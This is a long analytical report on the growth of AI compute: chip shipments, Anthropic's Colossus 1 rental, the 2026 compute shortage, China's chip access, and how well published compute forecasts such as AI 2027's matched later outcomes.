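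Epoch AI links the surge in AI compute to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, after which companies rushed to buy H100s. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion in the next. Better chips contributed little, since computing power per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Buyers moved to a much higher level of spending, which they can't do every year for long.

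Later growth had two sources:

growth of additions = growth of spending × growth of computing power per dollar

Growth in Nvidia's AI sales settled at about 70% a year, and computing power per dollar rose by an average of 45% a year from 2023 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.45 gives 2.5. The match is partly luck, because one figure covers Nvidia alone and the other covers all chips, but it is useful to separate spending from computing power per dollar because the latter improves in spurts. It barely rose before Blackwell chips took over, then roughly doubled each year. With spending growth fixed at 70%, additions would grow 1.8-fold a year during a standstill and 3.4-fold during a spurt.

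Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it wasn't statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. The first quarters with Rubin sales will be much more informative than another fit to the old data. Until then, forecasters have little reason to forecast growth below 2.5 on this evidence alone.

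Slower growth of the stock wouldn't be evidence of a new break either, because it can happen while additions keep growing at the same rate. The stock tripled in 2025 because two years of rapid additions were large relative to the small stock that preceded them. If additions keep growing exactly 2.5-fold a year, they rise from roughly 13 million H100e in 2025 to 33 million in 2026, and the stock grows from 20 million to 53 million, or 2.7-fold. The year after, it grows 2.6-fold, and its annual growth continues to fall toward 2.5-fold.

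### The TPU jump of 2026

A single chip family can jump much further in one quarter than the world total. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in computing power in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 chips that quarter, averaging 2.5 H100e each, up about 20% from 2.1 the quarter before.

At that pace, shipments would grow 16-fold in a year. But the January table puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2025 at 0.8 million H100e, so they grew 2.5-fold over the full year, in line with the world trend. The comparison is approximate because Broadcom's quarters don't match calendar quarters and the two figures come from different editions. Still, TPU shipments seem more likely to have fallen behind their trend and caught up within a quarter than to have moved to a faster trend.

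Two facts gave reason to expect the higher level to last. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of a newer model, the TPU 8i, during its third quarter. The company also expected its AI chip revenue to rise to $21.7 billion in the following quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. That total includes networking equipment and chips for OpenAI and Meta, so it is weaker evidence about TPUs than it seems. Both facts make a temporary shock less likely, but they are consistent with either a level shift or a slope change.

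The jump was modest relative to the world total. If world additions also grew 2.5-fold over the year, they reached nearly 10 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, and the extra million H100e from TPUs was about a tenth of those additions.

### The Colossus 1 deal

A developer's capacity can also jump through reallocation, as Anthropic's did when it rented Colossus 1 in May 2026. SpaceX owned the site by then, having acquired xAI. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of the site's capacity, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips available within the month.

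Anthropic loosened its usage limits the same day. It doubled how much paying subscribers could use Claude Code, its programming tool, in any five-hour period. It also stopped lowering the limits at peak hours for two plans and let developers send many more requests to its Opus models. Anthropic credited its other recent compute deals as well, so the new limits don't measure the effect of Colossus 1 alone.

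How large was the jump? The best estimates of Anthropic's earlier capacity are for the end of 2025:

| | Anthropic, end of 2025 | Colossus 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | about 1.4 GW | over 0.3 GW | about 21% |
| Computing power | 1.19 million H100e (0.84–1.72 million) | about 280,000 H100e | about 24% (16–33%) |

The 1.4 GW figure comes from a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors, and Epoch AI's range is 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although its power capacity in the memo was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip. On the other hand, Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e by itself, so a total above a million is plausible once Anthropic's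 other rented chips are included.

By May 2026 Anthropic had more compute than at the end of 2025, so the actual increase was smaller than 24%. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If its capacity grows at the same rate, it would ordinarily gain 24% in less than two months.

The Colossus 1 deal was unusually fast, taking a month because the data center was already running. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon was to bring nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026, and its 5 GW agreement with Google and Broadcom was to start delivering in 2027, so a forecaster could have entered both in a model well in advance.

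The deal did not change the world total, because it only transferred Colossus 1, which held about 2% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, from one user to another. SpaceXAI gave up compute equal to 44% of what it had at the end of 2025, but its newer site, Colossus 2, had been expanding. By mid-2026, SpaceX's two sites had about 1.4 million H100e. That left SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million at most, more than it had before the deal.

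Reallocation on this scale is becoming common for SpaceX, which has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 and a smaller number to Reflection AI, a model developer.

### The compute shortage of 2026

Anthropic rationed compute by lowering its limits at peak hours. Supply was growing fast that year, but Anthropic was short of compute because demand was growing faster. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. The amount of compute added worldwide grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 26% a quarter. Revenue doesn't track tokens exactly, since prices and the mix of customers also change, but those changes don't come close to explaining the difference between the two growth rates.

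In late May, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated trends in the world's capacity to serve tokens. Demand appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI concluded that if this continued, a shortage was probably near, especially for agents, whose long inputs take up a lot of memory. It expected that a shortage would raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller, cheaper ones.

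The hourly rental price of an AI chip had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Later contracts suggest that some buyers paid far more. Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month. If the chips are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to around 280,000 H100e, and the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. A survey in August 2025 found hourly prices of $1.30 to $1.60 on three-year contracts. One deal is weak evidence for the whole market, and Google may have paid extra for immediately available capacity.

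The shortage is a break that appears in prices and usage limits but not in chip sales. Sales stayed on trend through the spring because factories can't respond to unexpected demand within months. Prices and usage limits are therefore worth tracking. A sharp rise in rental prices is an early sign that buyers will order more chips, though it doesn't indicate how soon factories can deliver them.

The supply of AI services also grew faster than chip sales suggest. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute. Its Inference Performance Index rates chips on their arithmetic, their memory and the links between them, while H100e leave out memory and links. A forecast of agent capacity based on H100e would have been too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year. If the gap in growth rates persisted, it would be too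 low by a factor of 3.1 after two.

It is hard to say from a single year whether this will persist. The two measures diverge when new chips improve more in memory and communication than in arithmetic, and a later generation could improve more in arithmetic. The 4.6 figure measures what the chips sold could do, not how many of them developers assign to agents. Despite this growth, in mid-November Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply.

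### China's access to chips

National supply can collapse or recover with one change in the rules. Nvidia designed the H20, a much weaker relative of the H100, to comply with United States export limits, and sold it in China from February 2024 until Washington blocked it in April 2025. Epoch AI's January 2026 table shows the effect:

| 2025 | H20 chips sold | In H100e | World additions, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
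| First quarter | 362,000 | 54,000 | 2.7 million |
| Second quarter | 153,000 | 23,000 | 3.0 million |
| Third quarter | 17,000 | 2,600 | 3.9 million |

Sales of the H20, China's main legal source of Nvidia compute, fell by 95% in two quarters, while the world's additions of AI compute rose by more than 40%. The fall had no visible effect on the total because the H20 had supplied only 2% of it even at the start of the year.

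According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the United States had again approved limited exports of the H20 by late 2025, but Chinese regulators had barred companies from buying it, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. US approval therefore did not end the supply shock. Legal supply needs permission from both governments, so the probability that it resumes is lower than the probability of either approval alone.

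In 2026 a new United States rule opened a route for exporting the H200 to China. The H200 has about seven times the H20's arithmetic performance. Under the rule, it matters whether an export would divert chips from American customers. In a report, the Institute for Progress distinguishes two ways this could happen. Chinese orders could use up chips in stock that Americans would otherwise buy, or they could occupy factory capacity that would otherwise make comparable or better chips for Americans. The report found only weak public evidence that selling the existing stock of H200s would divert supply.

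Selling warehoused chips to China would also add to the world's running capacity, because those chips are idle, whereas new production for China that displaces production for the United States would mostly change who gets the compute. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 0.7 million H100e. Releasing them to China would have raised its total, then perhaps 2 million H100e, by about a third, but the world's total by only 3% or 4%.

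China's own production is too small to make up for Nvidia's absence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its share could fall to around 1% by 2028.

### What import data can detect

Even the figure of 2 million for China is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, or just over 5% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 H100e by then, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

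Trade records offer a separate check on smuggling, because the same shipment should appear in both countries' statistics. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling, though countries can also record goods in transit differently. The gap would buy around 90,000 H100s at about $35,000 each, a typical price for an H100 in a complete server. That is a seventh of the central smuggling estimate, so most smuggled chips must have come by other routes or gone unrecorded.

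Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate for China is roughly consistent with the other figures, which put its known chips at 1 million H100e and its smuggled chips at 660,000 H100e, together about 8% of the world total at the end of 2025.

Trade data are less suited to dating a jump. Customs codes group AI chips with ordinary processors and computers, as the World Trade Atlas points out, and trade values combine price with quantity. A switch from the H100 to a chip that costs 50% more would raise the recorded value of imports by 50% even if the number of chips stayed the same. Smugglers can also keep a shipment out of the relevant category by misdescribing the goods.

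Counting data centres is only a partial substitute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they cover only systems researchers have verified. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead tries to count the chips China has obtained by any route, and a companion article works backward from the compute Chinese developers need to train and run their models.

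The two approaches could legitimately give different results because Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally permit. Epoch AI excludes this compute from its smuggling estimates, and it doesn't appear in China's imports. A Chinese developer could therefore double its capacity by renting a data centre in Malaysia, much as Anthropic expanded by renting one in Memphis, without any change in China's customs records.

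## Published AI compute forecasts compared with outcomes

The record of measured AI compute has gaps, but it is good enough to score forecasts that predate it. The older forecasts are about the compute used in the largest training run, and the newer ones are mostly about the world's stock of chips. These two quantities can grow at different rates because a developer chooses how much of its capacity to use for any one run.

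### OpenAI's trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute used for well-known AI results since 2012. Where a paper described its model in enough detail, the researchers counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. The compute used in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, which is growth of 11.5-fold a year.

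OpenAI cautiously forecast that the trend could last several more years, and warned against being confident that it would end early. The largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. It also expected cost to limit the trend eventually. Two months later, Carey (2018) made the stronger claim in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth so far above Moore's law could not last many years.

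*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, extended the trend line. It put the trend at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out and just over a million by the end of 2021. A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second sustained for a day. The later trend values below continue from the 2021 value. The GPT-4 estimate comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, and the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run, comes from Epoch AI.

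| Model and release | 2018 trend (petaflop/s-days) | Estimated actual | Trend too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 20,000 | 3,640 | 5.5× |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 19 million | 230,000 | about 80× |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.6 billion | 5.8 million | about 1,000× |

Sources disagree about when the trend broke. *AI and Compute trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) dates the break to about when OpenAI published the trend, counting less than one doubling in the three years to 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. Lohn and Musser instead saw the trend continue more or less unbroken to GPT-3.

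Both can be defended, because the last run in OpenAI's data was an outlier. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, used about 1,700 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's figures, roughly 50 times the value on Lohn and Musser's trend line for that date. Compute only about doubled between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, while GPT-3 arrived eight months later than the trend line predicted.

Some of the error was probably in the original slope. In 2022 Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* reported a doubling time of six months for the whole period since deep learning took off, or growth of four times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth since 2020 at five times a year. OpenAI had fitted its line to a small set of famous results, and a few very small early runs or very large late ones can make such a line much steeper.

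A quick return to the pre-2012 growth rate, when training compute doubled about every two years, would also have been a poor forecast. At that rate after GPT-3, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used about 1/270 as much compute as Grok 4.

### The argument from cost

Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of staying on the 2018 trend. At Google's list prices, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450, so a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. The cost of such a model would pass that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and US GDP in June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, it would pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have broken.

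This was correct and nearly certain, since almost nothing that costs hundreds of millions of dollars can grow 11.5-fold a year for long. Predicting what would come next was harder. Lohn and Musser expected growth to slow rather than stop but gave no rate, and they advised policymakers to look to algorithms, skills and specialised applications for future progress. Training compute then went on growing about fivefold a year, so anyone who had concluded from their arithmetic that the era of scaling was nearly over was badly wrong.

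Their supporting numbers held up unevenly:

- **GPT-4.** They estimated at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days for the then unreleased model, about twice the later estimate. They had assumed a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3, so the near miss may owe something to luck.
- **Chip supply.** They put the flow of AI accelerators into data centres at about 35 million a year. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia in 2022 is 0.28 million H100e, or roughly 0.9 million chips of the A100 type that was standard then. Lohn and Musser had assumed that data centres took the same share of Nvidia's units as of its revenue, though they noted that data-centre chips cost much more than gaming cards.
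- **Parallel training.** They called the traffic between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models. But the number of chips in a leading run rose from about 24,000 for GPT-4 to about 100,000 faster ones for the models of early 2025, according to *Slowdown After 2028*.

The chip-supply figure was about 40 times too high, but correcting it would make the date at which one model needs every chip only about a year and a half earlier, mid-2024 instead of the end of 2025. The trend line is so steep that even large input errors barely change the date. Errors that large would matter in a forecast of whether growth will be threefold or fivefold.

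### Physical limits to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* revisited the question by examining four limits: power, chips, training data and latency (delays that adding more chips can't remove). Its forecast is for 2030, so nobody can score it yet, but the position on each limit is fairly clear.

Power at a single site doesn't limit today's training runs. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. If all of it trained one model for 100 days at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many as Grok 4's training took. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, runs will reach that size at about the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

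Chips look like a tighter constraint in the long run, because training compute has been growing about twice as fast each year as the flow of new chips. On the same assumptions, Grok 4's training run would have occupied about 1% of the world's stock in mid-2025. If both trends lasted to mid-2030, the largest run would need about 450 million H100e, a third of the stock. Longer runs or arithmetic with fewer bits per number would lower that share. But a developer would still have to outbid nearly everyone else for chips, and training would compete for them with serving its own paying users.

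There is less to measure on data. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names data and energy as bottlenecks that could slow or halt progress by 2030, but judges current trends consistent with continued improvement. Latency hasn't produced a visible break in training compute so far.

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that compute scaling would probably slow soon is also unresolved. Epoch reasoned that larger projects take longer to complete and that investors want to see returns before they commit to the next step. The fivefold trend doesn't refute this forecast, because it is fitted to all the data since 2020 and one flat year would hardly change it.

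### When compute was the easy part

Some compute forecasts were made only as one input to predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* multiplied together growth in spending, computing power per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Tom Davidson updated it in 2023. In a 2025 report card, John Crox compared both forecasts with Epoch AI's later data and projections. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses his report card.

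Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on computing power per dollar, but they left out the lengthening of training runs. Their large error was on algorithms. They expected better algorithms to cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but the later estimate was 3.0. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about an old image-recognition task, where the easy gains were already gone, and she wrote at the time that she had researched this part of her forecast least.

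An error of that kind compounds, so after five years effective compute (physical compute times algorithmic efficiency) would be (3.0 ÷ 1.3)⁵ ≈ 65 times the forecast, even if the forecast of chips and money were perfect.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) used a similar breakdown and projected that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2x) a year. A year later, Nathan Delisle's audit found that the evidence roughly supported this pace, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the projected trend. After two years, the projection still looked on track, and investment had exceeded the essay's forecast.

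The one-year check is weak because scatter of half an order of magnitude either way is as large as the growth forecast for the whole year. A model could fall within the range with no growth at all. After two years, the expected growth is twice the scatter, so the check starts to distinguish growth from no growth. Most of the essay's other predictions, on human-level AI, open models and government projects, don't affect whether its compute numbers were right.

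### The AI 2027 compute forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, in April 2025. The scenario's compute supplement, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (cited earlier), is the most detailed of these forecasts and the easiest to score.

Dean expected the world's stock to rise from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The growth rate has two factors:

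2.25 a year ≈ 1.35 (chip efficiency) × 1.65 (chip production)

Dean got the 1.35 by extending the historical trend in computing power per unit of chip area, and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He based the 1.65 on the supply of packaging and memory. Suppliers had announced plans to increase output of both about 1.6-fold a year, but output had grown 2.5-fold in 2024, so Dean assumed that they would beat their plans and double output every year. He then divided that doubling by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to package and newer memory stacks are taller.

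The table compares his path with Epoch AI's estimates, in millions of H100e. The figures in italics are extrapolations that assume yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold.

| | Dean: added | Epoch AI: added | Dean: stock at year end | Epoch AI: stock at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | about 7 |
| 2025 | 11 | about 13 | 18 | about 20 |
| 2026 | 25 | *33* | 40 | *53* |
| 2027 | 60 | *81* | 100 | *134* |

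Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low, because two errors partly cancelled. His starting stock was about a fifth too high, and he forecast 2.1-fold growth for the year when actual growth was almost threefold. Only the growth error carries over into later years.

The stock of AI compute seems to be ahead of Dean's projected path. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year measured. A Russian trade-press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), dates that year from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Applying this growth to the total in Epoch AI's January table gives a stock of about 33 million H100e in mid-2026, compared with about 27 million on Dean's path. The comparison mixes two editions of the data, so the gap of about a fifth is approximate.

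The outcome is uncertain as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, gave a total of just over 15 million H100e, with most of the last quarter's sales still missing. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports 17.1 million for early 2026, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Dean's forecast of 18 million was a little too high, almost exact or a little too low, depending on the edition of the data. Epoch AI also counts chips on delivery and doesn't subtract retired ones, whereas Dean forecast available compute. Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, so his forecast was too high by that measure.

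#### The parts of the forecast

TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 2.2-fold a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, close to the twofold growth Dean assumed. His wafer forecast was less accurate. He thought wafers were very unlikely to limit production in the next three years, and expected AI to need at most about 40% of the capacity of TSMC's two leading processes by 2027. Less than a year after his forecast, wafers on the newer process were limiting production, as described earlier. Dean had compared AI chips' wafer use with the combined total for both processes, so his estimate didn't show the shortage on the newer one.

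The power forecast was further off. Dean forecast 15 GW for AI data centres in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts their capacity at 29.6 GW. The gap comes from the power assumed per H100e rather than the number of chips. Dean assumed 750 watts per H100e for a whole data centre, but the Stanford figures reported by Business Today imply about 690 watts for the chips alone and 1,730 with cooling, networking and other equipment. OpenAI's disclosed capacity implies about 1,100 watts, and even at that lower figure 18 million H100e would need 20 GW. Anyone using this forecast to plan power stations would have built too few, even though its compute total was nearly right.

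The company forecasts vary more in accuracy. Dean estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and his growth rate for the leading company implies about 1.6 million a year later, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million. For xAI, he projected a gain of 1.3 million during 2025, to about 1.5 million, based on roughly $30 billion in announced server spending. xAI ended the year with about 640,000, and its two sites did not reach 1.4 million until around mid-2026, so announced spending was a poor guide to when the chips would be running.

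Dean also wrongly assumed that processing power was a strong proxy for inference, meaning the running of finished models, although he used memory bandwidth to estimate how many research agents a company could run. The 4.6-fold rise in agent capacity described earlier (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) far outpaced processing power. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200. The next generation, Rubin, should increase capacity by a factor of only about 2.2, so a forecaster who now extrapolates the 4.6-fold rise could overestimate growth. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 also delivered only about half the calculated throughput.

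#### How the forecasters graded themselves

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the pace of actual events with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, the quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but compute growth was "mostly on pace". The possible exception was the largest training run, since the graders thought that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They stressed that companies hide these figures and that they could have missed a larger run.

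Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about compute, so the overall result depends on how the grades are averaged. Averaging over all 15 gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging by category first gives 58% to 66%. The graders preferred the lower figures because they considered compute less central to the pace of AI than what the systems can do. For compute, the category's own grade is the relevant figure, and neither average is much use. That grade agrees with the outside data on the stock of compute, though the graders were scoring their own work.

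World AI compute capacity grew as fast as forecast or faster, while the largest known training run apparently did not get any bigger for a year. A forecast of one is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of the other, at least over a year or two.

### Memory forecasts: price and volume

Forecasts for memory have moved much further than those for compute. Recent ones put the value of the 2026 memory market at about 2.6 times an earlier projection. That doesn't mean 2.6 times as much memory:

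market value = price per bit × bits shipped

Because of factory lead times, memory output can't exceed plans by anything close to a factor of 2.6 within a year. If makers shipped 10% more bits than the earlier projection assumed, the average price per bit would have to be about 2.4 times the projected level (2.6 ÷ 1.1) to account for the rest. If they shipped no extra bits, higher prices would account for the whole factor of 2.6. This calculation counts a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory as higher prices.

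A compute model that treated the revised market value as a measure of supply would therefore greatly overestimate the number of AI chips. A price rise of that size mostly indicates that memory is scarce. It should leave the chip forecast for the next year almost unchanged, or lower it, and raise the forecast for later years, when factories built in response start to deliver. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips is only part of this market, so its volume needs a separate forecast.

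### Revenue and benchmark forecasts

Much of the talk about AI forecasts being too low is based on quantities other than compute. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

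The AI Digest survey for 2025 had 421 respondents, mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the survey's organisers, found the median forecast almost exact on two benchmarks, fairly close on two and well short on one. The median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion a year, about half the actual figure of $30.4 billion. The survey had no question on compute.

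About half of that revenue error, measured in logarithms, came from the starting point. The survey gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's figure for August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion:

30.4 ÷ 16 = 1.9 ≈ 1.36 (old baseline) × 1.40 (growth too low)

Compute forecasters run the same risk when they start from an old edition of the chip data. If the stock triples in a year, a baseline four months out of date is about 30% too low.

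Errors in revenue forecasts don't directly show how far off compute forecasts were. *AI 2027* forecast that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, about 40% less than the roughly $65 billion Anthropic was earning by Todd's account. TheScenario's figure for compute stock three months earlier was perhaps a fifth too low. Within a quarter, developers can sell more, raise prices or find better uses for the same chips, while new factories take much longer to add supply. High revenue is still a reason to forecast more capacity two or three years out, because it pays for the orders.

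Todd's explanation of his own errors applies better here. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up in AI progress was a lasting change in slope or a temporary shock, so he often forecast something halfway between, which was a reasonable hedge. The speed-up lasted, and by the end of 2025 he had switched to the faster trend.

### Do the errors lean one way?

For compute they don't:

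| Forecast | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended | Largest training run, 2025 | About 1,000× too high |
| Lohn and Musser | End of the 2018 trend | Right |
| Lohn and Musser | Compute for GPT-4 | About 2× too high |
| Cotra; Davidson | Growth of spending and of compute per dollar | Close |
| Dean | World stock, end of 2025 | About 10% too low |
| Dean | AI data-centre power, 2025 | 25% to 50% too low |
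| Dean | xAI's capacity, end of 2025 | More than 2× too high |

The largest error by far was an overestimate that came from extrapolating a very steep trend. Recent forecasts of world totals were too low, as revenue forecasts were, but only slightly. Forecasts for single companies can be far too high or far too low. These results give little support for a general correction such as "add 20% because everyone underestimates AI", even if it would have improved the revenue forecasts.

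The list also can't show much forecasting skill. One test of skill is whether a forecast beat a simple trend. In an older Epoch AI fit, Nvidia's installed computing power grew by a factor of 2.3 a year. Applied to Dean's starting stock of 8.5 million H100e, that rate gives 19.6 million for the end of 2025, slightly closer to the outcome than his forecast of 18 million. His model explains more, and its statements about packaging and wafers can be checked individually, but the extra detail didn't make its first-year total more accurate than the trend.

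One accurate forecast is also weak evidence of skill. A forecaster with no special insight could use the random walk described earlier, with σ = 0.3 and a drift estimated from five years of data. Their one-year-ahead forecasts would be within about 10% of the outcome roughly a quarter of the time.

Nor do several hits by one forecaster add up to as many tests. If *n* predictions have errors with correlation ρ, they tell us as much about the forecaster's average error as

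*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent predictions would. The seven compute items in the AI Futures Project's grading all depend on the same chip supply and the same demand. With ρ = 0.7, which is a guess, they are worth about 1.3 independent predictions. The forecasts also overlap with each other. Lohn and Musser extended OpenAI's trend. Dean took his efficiency rate from Epoch AI, whose data then supplied much of the outcome.

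All of these forecasts were also made and scored while spending on AI was rising, which favored methods that assume continued growth. None has been tested by a fall in orders. The same methods would have scored well in telecommunications until about 2000.

Some pending forecasts will be harder to grade than they look, including one that pairs a count of chips with a growth rate for computing power. In August 2026, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) used Epoch AI's figures to report that the world had about 20 million AI chips and was on pace for about 200 million by the end of 2028, doubling every nine months. But nine months is Epoch AI's doubling time for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. The number of chips grows more slowly because each generation is more powerful. If added computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold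 a year, the total at the end of 2028 would be nearly 340 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which could be consistent with 200 million physical chips.

Dean expects a total of 40 million H100e by the end of 2026. If additions keep growing at their current rate, the total would be 53 million. A sharp drop in orders would bring the total closer to his forecast, which could then prove accurate because of a slump he didn't predict.

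## Forecasts built from supply chains and construction sites

A supply-chain forecast adds up factories, orders, construction sites and power connections instead of continuing a fitted growth rate. Forecasters can date some jumps in advance this way, because next year's packaging line or data centre is often a half-finished building today. A slump in orders would also show in factories and on building sites months before it changed the amount of compute running. However, forecasters can't list projects that haven't started, and many of the projects they do list will never open.

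### From wafers to chips

For chips, the forecaster applies the bottleneck rule described earlier to wafers, packaging and memory:

chips = minimum of (logic wafers × good chips per wafer, packaging wafers × chips per packaging wafer, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

SemiAnalysis keeps separate models of chip factories, memory, accelerators and data centres and reconciles them. It also estimates shipments to more than 60 individual buyers, because the same wafer yields very different numbers of chips depending on the buyer. Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to use 437,000 of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026. A quarter of those wafers could instead make 0.7 million Nvidia Rubins or 1.5 million Google TPU v7s, which is about 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer.

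TSMC underestimated how many N3 wafers AI would need. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. N3 had mostly served phones and PCs until the main AI chip families all moved to it from older processes. That move increased AI's demand for N3 on top of the growth in demand for AI chips, and a forecast of total AI demand would have missed it.

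Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that chip factories cost little compared with what buyers already pay for AI hardware, and that Nvidia could afford to subsidise a whole new generation of them, so a lack of money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle to building more. But TSMC bears the risk of owning an idle factory if demand fades before it opens, whereas if it builds too little, it will only miss some extra sales. Suppliers' expansion plans are therefore likely to be cautious, and a forecaster who treats them as a forecast of demand will tend to underestimate it.

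TSMC had no spare cleanroom space, so it planned to run N3 above its rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and move some production steps to other factories. The other quick source of supply was wafers diverted from phones. Given the production times described earlier, a wafer started for AI instead of phones could yield finished chips within about four months.

Phone makers had placed orders expecting slightly higher sales in 2026. But expensive memory was pushing up phone prices, and Chiam and colleagues saw signs that sales would fall by 10% or a little more. If phone makers gave up 12% of their wafers, TSMC could make roughly 340,000 more Rubins. Finding memory for them would be harder. Chiam and colleagues thought memory makers had already planned for a 10–15% fall in consumer devices, so a forecaster who added the memory freed by such a fall would count it twice.

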